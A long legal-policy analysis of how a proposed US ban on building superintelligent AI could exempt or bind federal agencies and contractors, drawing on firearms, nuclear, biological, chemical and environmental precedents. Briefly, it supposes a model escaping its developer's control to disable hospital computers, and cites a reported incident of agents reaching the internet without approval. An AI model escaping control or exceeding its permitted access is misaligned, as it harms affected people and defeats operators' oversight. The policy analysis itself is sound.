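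J. D. Farmer, a private collector, applied to the federal firearms bureau for permission to make a machine gun, and argued that the bureau's approval would itself put the gun "under the authority of" the United States. In *Farmer v. Higgins* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the argument because it would have turned a ban into a licensing system. Private companies that guard nuclear power plants didn't rely on that phrase. Congress passed a separate provision in 2005 that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorise their guards to carry machine guns.

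An AI ban with the same phrase would raise the same problem. If a letter of approval from any official put a training run "under the authority of" the United States, an agency could exempt any company it favored. Judges would probably limit the exemption to models for the government's own use, as they did with machine guns, but drafters could write that limit into the ban so that courts would not have to infer it.

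Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts how companies collect fingerprints and face scans, exempts contractors, subcontractors and agents of a state agency or local government "when working for" that body. In *Enriquez v. Navy Pier, Inc.* (2022), a worker sued the non-profit company that runs Navy Pier, a Chicago tourist attraction owned by a public authority. An Illinois appeals court held that the exemption protected the company. The exemption therefore depends more on who the work is for than on whether it sounds governmental. It covers only work for state and local bodies, so it does not protect contractors working for the federal government.

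The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 is much less favourable to contractors. It bars most private employers from giving their workers lie-detector tests, but does not apply to the federal government as an employer. It also allows the federal government to test a defence contractor's employees for counterintelligence purposes, with similar provisions for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work and the intelligence agencies. This exemption covers only tests that the government gives, so a defence contractor that tests its own staff breaks the law like any other company, unless another exemption applies.

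These clauses would give different results in the two test cases, if each were written into an AI ban with federal agencies in mind.

| Clause in the ban | Case B: university at a national laboratory | Case C: company in its own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of contractors | Covered | Covered |
| Exempts work "under the authority of" the United States | Exempt | Probably exempt, if the contract calls for the model |
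| Exempts contractors "when working for" a federal agency | Exempt | Exempt until the company uses the model for itself |
| Exempts only what the government does with its own staff | Covered | Covered |

The polygraph law's approach suits an AI ban best if legislators mainly want to keep forbidden models away from companies. It would be inconvenient for the Energy Department, which would have to move the work to a laboratory run by federal employees or hire the researchers directly. But that requirement is also the approach's main advantage, because the department couldn't exempt a project just by signing a contract.

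### State injury claims against contractors

The ban discussed so far is federal, but contractors must also obey state law. For example, if the model in case C escaped the company's control and disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue for negligence under state law even if Congress had exempted the company from the federal ban.

The company's best defence would come from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed in the sea, and the pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, but the government's contract had required that design. The Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about. Otherwise juries could in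 effect overrule the military's choice of design.

*Boyle* displaces only state law, so it doesn't protect a contractor that breaks a federal ban. It also rarely fits AI. The Court said that a supplier would generally get no protection for a stock product, or for a defect in something the government's specifications didn't cover. A Pentagon contract might specify how well a model must perform and leave the company to decide how to train and contain it. That resembles the Court's example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling power, so the manufacturer can still add the safety features that state law requires.

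Until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), lower courts had given military contractors more protection than this. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and detonated it, killing five people and injuring 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, survived with a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had let the man borrow tools he didn't need for his job and walk around the base unsupervised for nearly an hour, against the Army's instructions.

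The Fourth Circuit had dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court revived it, 6–3. Justice Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government directed it to do what it is being sued for. He added that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to, citing a statute that protects those who carry out nuclear weapons tests. In dissent, Justice Alito argued that the Constitution keeps the states out of war altogether. He expected Fluor to blame the military at trial, which would let a jury second-guess commanders' decisions about a base in a war zone.

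A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* says that, after the ruling, contractors must show "a close link between the challenged conduct and a specific federal policy". A Pentagon contract to train a large model would provide that link for the training, but not for careless security around the model unless the Pentagon had also ordered the security arrangements.

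### Whether a state ban could reach federal work

If a state banned AI development, it could not apply the ban to a federal agency without Congress's permission. The constitutional rule of intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors. It is less clear how far the rule protects contractors from laws that apply to everyone equally.

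Thomas's opinion in *Hencely* strongly supports the states' power to regulate federal contractors. He wrote that a state may tax and regulate them as it would any other business, unless a federal statute provides otherwise. One of his examples was a Second World War case in which the Court let Pennsylvania apply its minimum milk prices to a dairy that supplied an Army camp, even though the Army paid more as a result.

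But a national laboratory, unlike the private dairy that supplied the milk, belongs to the government. Government ownership mattered in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988). Esto Miller was a maintenance worker at a federally owned uranium plant near Piketon, Ohio, that Goodyear ran for the Energy Department. He fell from a scaffold that had a protruding bolt, in violation of state safety rules, and claimed the extra compensation that Ohio gives workers whose employers break such rules. Justice Marshall wrote that a federal facility doing federal work is shielded from direct state regulation, even if a private contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly authorises the regulation. Miller won because Congress had authorised it in a statute that let states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal property.

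Washington State relied on the same statute in *United States v. Washington* (2022) and lost. A 2018 state law had made it easier for sick workers at Hanford, a former plutonium plant, to claim compensation, by presuming that their work had caused certain illnesses. The law applied only to people who worked for the federal government there, mostly through contractors. The Court unanimously struck it down because it put a burden on the federal government that other employers didn't bear, and Congress had not clearly allowed that. A state ban on AI development that named national laboratories would fail for the same reason. A ban on every developer in the state would not discriminate, but it might still regulate the laboratories directly.

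The most relevant recent cases are about private immigration detention. California banned private detention centres in 2019, and in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) the Ninth Circuit held, 8–3, that the ban was probably unconstitutional as applied to centres holding people for the federal immigration agency. The agency relied on private companies for almost all its detention in California, so the ban would have let the state decide how the agency did its job. The Third Circuit reached a similar result, 2–1, on a New Jersey law in *CoreCivic v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025). But in *Nwauzor v. GEO Group* (2025), a panel of the Ninth Circuit required GEO to pay detainees in Washington State the state's minimum wage. The wage law made detention more expensive but did not forbid the government to use contractors.

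An AI ban is more like California's law than like a minimum wage, because it would stop the contractor from doing the job at all. The conflict is also unusually direct, since a company that has promised the Pentagon a model above the threshold cannot deliver it without breaking a state law against training it. Fluor, by contrast, could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina's negligence law. A licensing rule would probably fail too. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court reversed a builder's conviction for working on an Air Force base without a state licence, because requiring one would let Arkansas review the federal government's choice of contractor.

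But the detention cases came before *Hencely*, and a judge who took Thomas's words literally might decide that only Congress can exempt a contractor from a general state law. The chance that a state ban could lawfully stop a training run is perhaps 1 in 12 at a national laboratory and perhaps 1 in 4 for a company's federal work in its own data centre. Neither estimate applies to the company's commercial models, because a federal contract gives it no constitutional protection for work it does for other customers.

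Congress could let state bans apply to federal contractors, as it did with state workers' compensation laws, or it could override those bans. If a federal ban did neither, judges would have to decide whether Congress had meant to allow stricter state rules for contractors.

### Cases B and C

A ban worded "no person or entity", with no clause on contractors, covers both the university in case B and the company in case C. If the ban also covers the agency, neither can argue that the agency validly authorised the work. The university's lawyers would probably want a written opinion from the Justice Department before letting the project start. The company has more to gain from taking the risk, and secrecy would make a lawsuit less likely. But a later administration could prosecute, and the penalty is dissolution, so the directors would be relying on everyone who knew about the work to keep it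 secret.

If a ban exempts contractors, companies may take federal contracts to escape it. This would be easy if the exemption required only a contract. Most of the leading American developers already have one. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1, so a company without a contract could get one cheaply. An exemption for "federal contractors" would therefore cover nearly all the companies that Sanders and Casar want to restrain.

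If the exemption covers only the work itself, as it does in Illinois, a company couldn't use a contract for the Pentagon's payroll software to justify training a forbidden model for sale. It could still train the model for the Pentagon and then use it elsewhere, because under the Pentagon's usual terms a supplier keeps ownership of the software it develops and gives the government a licence. Sanders and Casar's summary includes a penalty for trying to "circumvent" the ban, which might apply to a sham contract but would be harder to apply to a real contract for a model the Pentagon wanted.

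Drafters could instead require the government to take the finished model and the company to delete its copies. Inspectors would have to verify the deletion, since a copy of a model fits on a few hard drives. Even a company that complied would keep engineers who had learned at public expense how to build a forbidden model, and it could use their knowledge once the ban expired or it won another exempt contract.

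## The forms a national-security exemption can take

If the Sanders-Casar ban came close to passing, the Pentagon would probably ask for an exemption, and drafters would look for wording in existing laws. Some exempt a whole field, some exempt a particular purpose or a single task, and others let the President grant exemptions one at a time.

### Leaving out a whole field

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest wording. Article 2 excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An agency doesn't have to apply for this exclusion or tell anyone it is relying on it. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it also covers contractors. If an AI development ban used the same words, the company in case C would be exempt as long as its model for the Pentagon had no other purpose.

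The main limit is the word "exclusively". A company that sells the same system to an army and a hospital chain has to follow the Act when it deals with the hospitals.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's official explanation, justifies the military exclusion partly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. That reason doesn't apply in the United States, where Congress has ample power over the armed forces and exempting them from a ban would be its choice.

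According to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, negotiators settled the exclusion in the last stages of their talks, and officials probably can't easily separate national security from public security. The Act covers police who hunt burglars but not intelligence agencies that hunt spies, and a counterterrorism unit could plausibly claim to be inside or outside it. The EU's Court of Justice might also narrow the exclusion for companies. In 2020 it held that EU privacy law applied when Britain ordered telephone companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security.

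### Exempting a purpose

The federal biological-weapons statute makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent "for use as a weapon". Congress defined that phrase to cover any purpose "other than prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". An Army laboratory and a university laboratory working on an anthrax vaccine both rely on this definition. Neither needs permission under this section, but a jury may later disagree with them about the purpose of the work.

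Since 2001 it has also been a crime to possess a type or quantity of agent that such a purpose doesn't reasonably justify. This makes a false claim of vaccine research easier to disprove, for example by showing that someone has far more anthrax than a vaccine laboratory needs.

An AI ban would have trouble using the same test. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and a more capable model is usually better for both. There is no obvious level of capability that only an attacker would want. A weapons laboratory could describe almost any model as protection against a rival's model, so an exemption for "protective" AI research might cover most of the AI work the Pentagon wanted to do.

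Two neighbouring sections of the biological-weapons law make explicit exceptions for the government. One bars certain people, such as fugitives and convicted felons, from possessing the most dangerous germs, but does not apply to "any duly authorized United States governmental activity". The other forbids anyone to make or possess the smallpox virus, except "by, or under the authority of", the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and sets a minimum sentence of 25 years.

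The exemption in the smallpox ban is worded like the one in the machine-gun ban, but it names one official. A general who wanted to work with smallpox would have to persuade the Health Secretary. Congress could similarly let only the head of the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence authorise a forbidden model. The President could still dismiss a department head who refused, though the dismissal would attract attention.

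### Permission for a single task

The chemical-weapons statute in the U.S. Code bars any person from developing, producing, possessing or using a chemical weapon. An exemption lets federal agencies keep, transfer or receive one "pending destruction of the weapon", but not develop, produce or use one. The exemption also protects people whom an appropriate officer has authorised to hold a weapon and, in an emergency, any "otherwise nonculpable person" who is trying to seize or destroy it.

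Like any exemption that names agencies, this one also helps to show that the ban covers them in the first place.

An exemption like the chemical weapons statute's, which covers weapons held "pending destruction", would let the Department of Artificial Intelligence hold the models it must test and delete, but drafters would have to change a few things. "Pending destruction" does not clearly include running a model to see what it can do. The statute also sets no deadline, and the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons only in July 2023, almost 25 years after the statute passed. An AI ban would also need to limit copies as well as holders, because transferring a model, unlike transferring a shell, usually creates a second copy.

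### Exemptions that the President grants

Most federal pollution laws bind agencies but let the President excuse them. Under the federal hazardous-waste statute, he may exempt a federal facility if he decides this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". The exemption lasts at most a year, and he has to make a new determination to renew it. He may not grant one because an agency lacks the money to comply, unless he asked Congress for that money and Congress refused. Until May 2000, he also had to send Congress a list of exemptions each January, with his reasons.

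The Clean Air Act's section on the *Control of pollution from Federal facilities* uses the same standard for any "emission source" that belongs to the executive branch. A law that restricts the fuels power plants may burn is stricter, because the President must also find that a federal plant is part of uniquely military property before he can exempt it. If an AI ban had that condition, he could not exempt a model that helped the Pentagon with its accounts.

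The Toxic Substances Control Act has a much looser exemption. If the President decides that a waiver is "necessary in the interest of national defense", the head of the EPA must grant it, and the waiver has no time limit. The EPA must keep a written record of the reasons, which a judge can examine in private. It normally publishes a notice as well, but the President can ask it to notify only the House and Senate Armed Services Committees.

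Presidents can use these powers during a lawsuit. In 2021 the Air Force lowered the minimum height for some jets training over the high desert of Oregon and Nevada to 100 feet, according to OPB's *President Trump OKs supersonic jets over Owyhee desert* (2026). The Oregon Natural Desert Association, a conservation group, sued in 2023, alleging that the aircraft were dropping flares and radar-confusing chaff into waterways without a Clean Water Act permit. In April 2026 Trump's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) exempted the training from most water-pollution rules for a year. It cited the lawsuit by name and gave no reason beyond the "paramount interest" of the country. The group dropped its suit within weeks, according to the Justice Department's *Challenge Dropped to Air Force's Fighter Jet Training Operations in Eastern Oregon*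 (2026).

The Pentagon has also asked Congress for permanent exemptions. Congress has granted some, including ones on migratory birds and marine mammals, and resisted others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)*. *Military Training*, a 2008 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the Pentagon's case for three more. It concluded that the department had "not made a sound business case" for them, and that the department's own data did not confirm that environmental laws harmed readiness. An agency's request for an exemption is therefore weak evidence that it needs one.

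### The forms compared

| Exemption | Who decides | Standard | How long | Who is told | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field: EU AI Act | The agency or company itself | "Exclusively" military, defence or national-security purposes | No limit | Nobody | Yes, if someone disputes the purpose |
| Purpose: biological weapons | The researcher, and later a jury | Protective, research or other peaceful purpose | As long as the purpose lasts | Nobody | Yes, in a prosecution |
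| Single task: chemical weapons | Congress, in the statute, though individuals need authorisation | Holding the weapon until its destruction | Until destruction, with no deadline | Nobody | Yes, in a prosecution |
| Case by case: hazardous waste | The President | "Paramount interest of the United States" | One year, renewable | Congress, until 2000 | Barely |
| Case by case: toxic substances | The President | Necessary for national defence | No limit | The public, or two committees in secret | Barely, though a judge can see the record |

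Prosecutors work for the same President as a federal laboratory's staff, so the agency's own lawyers would usually make the final decision on whether any of the first three exemptions applies.

A case-by-case exemption at least requires the President to sign a document, but it is the hardest kind to challenge because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the President. Drafters who wanted more scrutiny could give the decision to a cabinet secretary instead. The Marine Mammal Protection Act, for example, lets the Secretary of Defense exempt military activities for up to two years at a time.

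### Groom Lake

The Air Force has a secret base near Groom Lake, Nevada, commonly known as Area 51. In 1994, former workers and Helen Frost, the widow of another worker, filed two lawsuits over hazardous waste there. They said that burning the waste in the open had poisoned workers, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998). One lawsuit accused the Air Force of breaking the hazardous-waste law, and the other accused the EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish what it found.

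The suit against the Air Force never reached trial. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall invoked the state secrets privilege over ten kinds of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force would not confirm that the base had ever held hazardous waste. All of Frost's claims depended on proving that it had, so the judge ruled against her.

The suit against the EPA accomplished more. A few months after the suit began, the agency inspected the base, and the Air Force gave it an inventory of the waste. But the statute also required the EPA to make its reports public, with no exception for secrets. The trial judge, Philip Pro, ruled that the EPA had to publish them unless the President exempted the base. President Clinton granted an exemption on 29 September 1995.

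President Clinton's exemption excused the base only from disclosing classified information to unauthorised people, so the rules on storing and burning waste still applied, and EPA inspectors could still visit. President Carter had gone much further in 1980, when he exempted Fort Allen, a military base in Puerto Rico, from the whole hazardous-waste statute and other environmental laws.

On appeal, the workers argued that Congress had created the presidential exemption to replace the state secrets privilege in cases like theirs. If the Air Force could withhold everything anyway, they reasoned, no president would need to exempt a base. In the Ninth Circuit's *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), Judge Rymer answered that an exemption frees a facility from a legal duty, while the privilege keeps evidence out of court. She also upheld Clinton's exemption, because Congress had left it to the President to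 judge what was in the country's paramount interest. She wrote that a citizen might still sue over whether an exemption met that standard, but that the government could use the privilege in that case too. In November 1998, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the workers' appeal.

Clinton explained his decision to Congress in a 1996 letter, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996). He wanted to "eliminate any potential uncertainty" that the lawsuit had created, though he did not concede that the law required anyone to reveal secrets. He and President George W. Bush then kept renewing the exemption. The White House's (2002) determination, issued seven years after the first, repeated it almost word for word. The one-year limit made each president sign the exemption, but the near-identical wording doesn't suggest that anyone carefully reconsidered it.

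Still, Clinton's exemption is a better model for an AI ban than most because it allowed secrecy without waiving the underlying rules. A president could excuse a classified laboratory from publishing details of its computers but still hold it to the ban, and inspectors with security clearances could check that it complied. A field exclusion like the EU's would free the laboratory from both the publication requirement and the ban.

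### Navy sonar

The Navy finds quiet submarines with sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for the echo. In 2007 it planned 14 training exercises off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, believed the noise could deafen whales or drive them ashore. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without one documented injury from sonar.

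The exercises needed several kinds of exemption. In January 2007 the Deputy Secretary of Defense exempted them from the Marine Mammal Protection Act for two years. Among other conditions, ships had to post lookouts, reduce the sonar's power when a marine mammal came within 1,000 yards, and switch it off when one came within 200.

Two other statutes still applied. One protects coastal waters. The other required a detailed environmental impact statement, but the Navy had written only a shorter assessment, which concluded that the exercises would do no significant harm. The environmental group sued under both statutes, and in January 2008 a federal judge let the training continue on six conditions. The Navy accepted four but objected to switching off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reducing its power in sea conditions that make sound travel unusually far near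 the surface.

The administration responded with two more exemptions. President Bush excused the Navy from the coastal statute, which allows exemptions in the "paramount interest of the United States". The statute on impact statements has no such clause, so the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees that statute, relied on its own regulation about "emergency circumstances". The council let the Navy train under the safeguards in the marine-mammal exemption, with some additional reporting and research.

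The Ninth Circuit doubted that this was an emergency. The Navy had known from the start that it might need an impact statement, and the judges thought a court order against the Navy was entirely predictable. They also calculated from the Navy's figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and disturb them 170,000 times.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court lifted the two disputed conditions on the Navy's training without deciding whether the emergency exemption was lawful. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that even if the Navy had broken the law, its need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the plaintiffs. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the White House council had no power to excuse an agency from a statute. As Lightbody pointed out in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, the exemption's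 lawfulness was never settled because the exercises were due to end before a trial could take place.

An administration could try the same thing with an AI ban. If Congress wrote no exemption, the Department of Artificial Intelligence might issue a regulation exempting "emergencies" and then declare a rival's progress an emergency. Even if the regulation was probably illegal, a judge might let the training continue during the lawsuit. To prevent this, drafters could state that the ban has only the exemptions in its text.

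Part of Roberts's reasoning would help opponents of a military AI project. He found it relevant that the Navy, which had 40 years of experience with sonar, was not "conducting a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". Opponents could point out that nobody has any experience with superintelligence.

### What happens when an AI exemption runs out

A one-year limit would restrain an AI project less than it restrains a polluter. Aircraft have to stop dropping flares when their exemption expires, but an agency could just fit the 347-day training run in case A into a single exemption and would still have the model afterward.

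If the ban also covers possession, the agency would then have to delete the model or ask for a renewal. The President would probably grant one, because the country would already have paid for the model and might be using it. There is perhaps a 1 in 30 chance that a judge would set aside a president's finding that the model served the country's paramount interest. Drafters who want a time limit to have any effect should make it shorter than a training run and require the agency to delete the model when the limit expires, unless Congress votes to keep it.

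### How current AI rules treat defence and intelligence

The EU has postponed many of the AI Act's duties since passing it. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide by the compliance company Modulos, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for an important group of high-risk systems. The guide still describes exclusively military AI as outside the Act and AI with both military and civilian uses as inside it, so the postponement does not seem to have changed the defence exclusion.

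The Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries best known for its human rights court, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty excludes national defence. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A military laboratory that trained a forbidden model would therefore be outside the treaty under both the defence and research exclusions.

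The White House budget office issued the main rules on civilian agencies' use of AI in April 2025. Agencies must test and monitor "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives a benefit, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the requirements for a particular system. The rules exclude AI in "national security systems", which by statute include systems for intelligence, weapons and military command, but not routine administration such as payroll. Because the exclusion depends on what a system does, the rules still cover some of the Pentagon's AI.

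President Biden approved separate rules for national-security systems in October 2024. They forbade some uses outright, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Because they were executive policy, a later president could change them without asking Congress. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use. None of these policies limits how large or capable a model an agency may train.

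### The Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act

In June 2026, Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that would require human oversight and a manual override for AI-enabled weapons. According to Axios, they wrote it after the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled publicly over the military's use of the company's AI in classified settings. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged that in court.

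The U.S. Senate bill *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would make it the Pentagon's policy "to maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with continuous human oversight. Before the department began to prototype or formally develop a system, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would have to verify, among other things, that people could exercise appropriate judgment over its use of force and that testing plans were in place. The system would need a second review before it entered service. Each approval would last three years and also cover substantially similar systems.

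This review requirement comes closer to limiting development than the other American rules do, because a project could fail the review before anyone built it. But the reviewers would work for the department that wanted the system. They would assess whether it was controllable and lawful, not how much computation it had taken to train.

The bill also has ten exceptions, several of them large. They include mines, unarmed platforms, and cyber capabilities that officials reasonably judge to be non-lethal. Another covers autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This may only be clumsy drafting, since the list is meant to contain types of autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon could use it to argue that a general-purpose model needs no review. The exception for non-lethal cyber capabilities is especially at odds with the Sanders-Casar bill, which treats hacking as one of the traits that make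 a model too dangerous to build.

The last exception is for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense could use one if he found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, told the congressional defence committees, and heard no objection from any of them within 30 days. This would give Congress more control than any of the pollution laws do, but a court might strike it down. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto, and a committee's objection does not meet that requirement. Drafters of an AI ban could avoid the problem by having an exemption take effect only after both houses had voted for it and the President had signed it.

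Even with systems within the exceptions, the Secretary could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, to track people in the United States without a warrant unless another law allowed it, or to kill without appropriate human judgment. Congress could still permit any of these uses in a later statute.

Other senators have proposed similar limits. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told NOTUS in June that she expected her own bill to become part of the annual defence policy act for 2027. The limits under discussion for that act also concerned nuclear launches, spying on Americans and killing without human authorisation.

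### Limits on use and limits on development

All these proposals assume that the Pentagon will have very capable AI, and they restrict how the Pentagon uses it. That makes sense when the harm comes from a particular use. A model that could pick targets doesn't kill anyone until somebody connects it to a weapon, so a rule about connecting it can prevent the deaths.

A limit on use works less well for the danger that Sanders and Casar describe. In the July incident they cite, OpenAI's agents reached the internet on their own, without approval. A rule telling operators how to use a model may not help if the model can act against their instructions. A limit on use is also easier to abandon. A president who changed his mind could put an existing model to a forbidden use the same day, whereas an agency that had never trained the model would need most of a year.

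Drafters should be careful about borrowing exemptions from laws on the use of AI. The EU's exclusion for military AI exempts armies from rules on buying and using AI systems, but other law, such as the law of war, still governs how they use them. The same wording in a development ban would let any defence contractor build what the ban is meant to prevent, and no other law would stop it.

Drafters can also exempt some prohibited acts and not others, as Congress did for chemical weapons. In the Sanders-Casar bill, an exemption from "possess" alone would let the new department hold a seized model but not run it, because the bill counts internal use as deployment. To test the model, the department would also need an exemption from "deploy", which drafters could limit to tests on computers not connected to the internet. An agency that wanted to train a new model would need an exemption from "develop",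 but the department's duties don't require it to train one.

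## What earlier technology bans did with government programmes

Earlier bans on dangerous technologies dealt with the government's own work in three main ways. Congress forbade private nuclear weapons but authorised the government to make them. President Nixon gave up biological weapons for the whole government and kept only defensive research. Federal officials have mostly restricted public money for research on human embryos and for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, leaving privately funded laboratories alone.

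### A ban with one agency left out

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the American nuclear programme under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to let companies run reactors under licence, but kept the ban on weapons. The current text, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful "for any person, inside or outside of the United States" to knowingly help develop an atomic weapon, or to make, possess or use one. Violators face at least 25 years in prison.

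The ban applies "except as provided in section 2121", which authorises the commission to do military research and produce weapons if the President consents at least once a year. He may also direct the commission to deliver weapons to the Pentagon, or let the Pentagon make its own.

The ban on atomic weapons applies to any "person", which the U.S. Code defines to include American states, foreign governments and every federal agency except the Atomic Energy Commission. The Army therefore could not lawfully build a bomb on its own initiative. An AI ban written the same way might let the Energy Department train a forbidden model but still cover the CIA and the National Institutes of Health. That exemption would be much narrower than one for the whole government.

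Congress abolished the commission in the 1970s. Its weapons work passed to what is now the Energy Department, and its job of regulating civilian reactors went to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. The ban is only part of the reason, because the necessary uranium or plutonium is also scarce and very expensive to make. Congress never meant the ban to limit the government's own arsenal, and it didn't; the arsenal passed 31,000 warheads in 1967.

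### The Energy Department as its own regulator

Congress mostly left it to the exempt agency to check that its own work was safe. The Energy Department and its predecessors have regulated nuclear and worker safety at their own facilities since 1946, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002). GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003) reports that almost all other federal facilities have to meet standards set by outside regulators.

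By the 1990s few people defended this arrangement. Rocky Flats had led to a criminal case, and many other sites were badly contaminated. In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that she would seek outside regulation of worker safety, and two years later an advisory committee concluded that self-regulation had failed and that the department had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny (Jones 1999, *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, testimony to Congress).

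O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, decided to test outside regulation before committing to it. In 1998 NRC staff simulated regulation at three sites: the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge and a fuel-storage basin at Savannah River in South Carolina. The NRC found no serious safety problems and said it could license the first two immediately. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates ordinary workplaces, found 75 violations at Oak Ridge. They classed 54 as serious and calculated that a private employer would have owed $75,000.

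The next secretary, Bill Richardson, abandoned the plan in February 1999 because he thought the costs would outweigh the benefits. Jones, an official at the GAO, told Congress that the department's cost estimates looked inflated. The largest item was $75 million to dismantle two disused accelerators at Berkeley, which the laboratory had always intended to do. The figure came from a 1992 report, and the laboratory had since told the department that the real cost would be about half that.

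In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, NRC chairman Dicus (1999) argued that outside regulation of the Department of Energy would remove an "inherent conflict of interest" and expose the department's decisions to more public scrutiny. Her view warrants some caution because the NRC would have gained a large new role. But she told Congress that the NRC was not seeking the work and would need more money and staff to do it.

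None of the three sites did weapons work, so the trials are weak evidence about how outside regulation would affect a military programme. Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the department on its defence sites. In 1998 the board opposed outside regulation of those sites, warning that a regulator could cause delays that harmed national security. A regulator might also have made the board redundant. Congress left the basic arrangement in place.

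The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot fine the Energy Department or close a building. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes it as the only federal body that independently oversees safety at the roughly 100 defence nuclear facilities. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's approval, so he can weaken the board by leaving seats empty. It fell to two members in January 2025. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that Patricia Lee became the only member when the acting chairman's term ended that October. GAO had warned that a board of one could not issue recommendations or hold hearings.

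The department has also been giving the board less information. In *Report to Congress*, Lee (2026) wrote in January that the department had not formally refused any request, but that some of its answers were long overdue. Her staff had spent five months trying to discuss fire safety at an underground laboratory for nuclear experiments. Meanwhile, officials conditionally exempted the laboratory from some fire-safety rules, although an expert analysis had found no technical justification for this.

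In July Lee (2026) reported eight outright refusals and called the board's problems with access "the most significant in its history". The department had stopped inviting the board's staff to some safety meetings and withheld schedules for hazardous experiments in Nevada. In some cases it argued that the material was for internal use or went beyond the board's role. The board then stopped posting many of its routine safety reports while it worked with the department on a review for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in November.

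An advisory board would be a poor check on an agency exempted from an AI ban. An administration could disable the board without changing the law, by leaving its seats empty or ignoring its letters. Inspectors who continuously monitored the agency's computers would not depend on its replies, but they would need the power to halt a training run.

### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Supporters of an AI ban make a similar claim about superintelligence.

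President Nixon's 1969 order on biological weapons bound the government but created no crime and applied to no private citizen. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined the biological programme to research and development for defence. It still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs needed to work out what defences the country required, but did not define how far such research could go. A committee of senior officials was to review the programme each year and report to the President. The order gave no role to Congress or any outside inspector.

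Nixon gave up little when he renounced germ weapons. Many of his advisers doubted that they were useful in war, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In the same memorandum he kept chemical weapons so that the United States could retaliate if another country used them first. His decision shows that a government can renounce a weapon it doesn't greatly value, but it is weaker evidence that a government would renounce advanced AI than if he had given up a weapon the country valued highly.

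The Army destroyed its stocks, and part of its main germ-warfare centre, Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer laboratory. Nixon extended his order to toxins in February 1970. But in 1975 the Senate's Church Committee, which was investigating the intelligence agencies, heard that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. The CIA had found it during an internal review, five years after it should have been destroyed.

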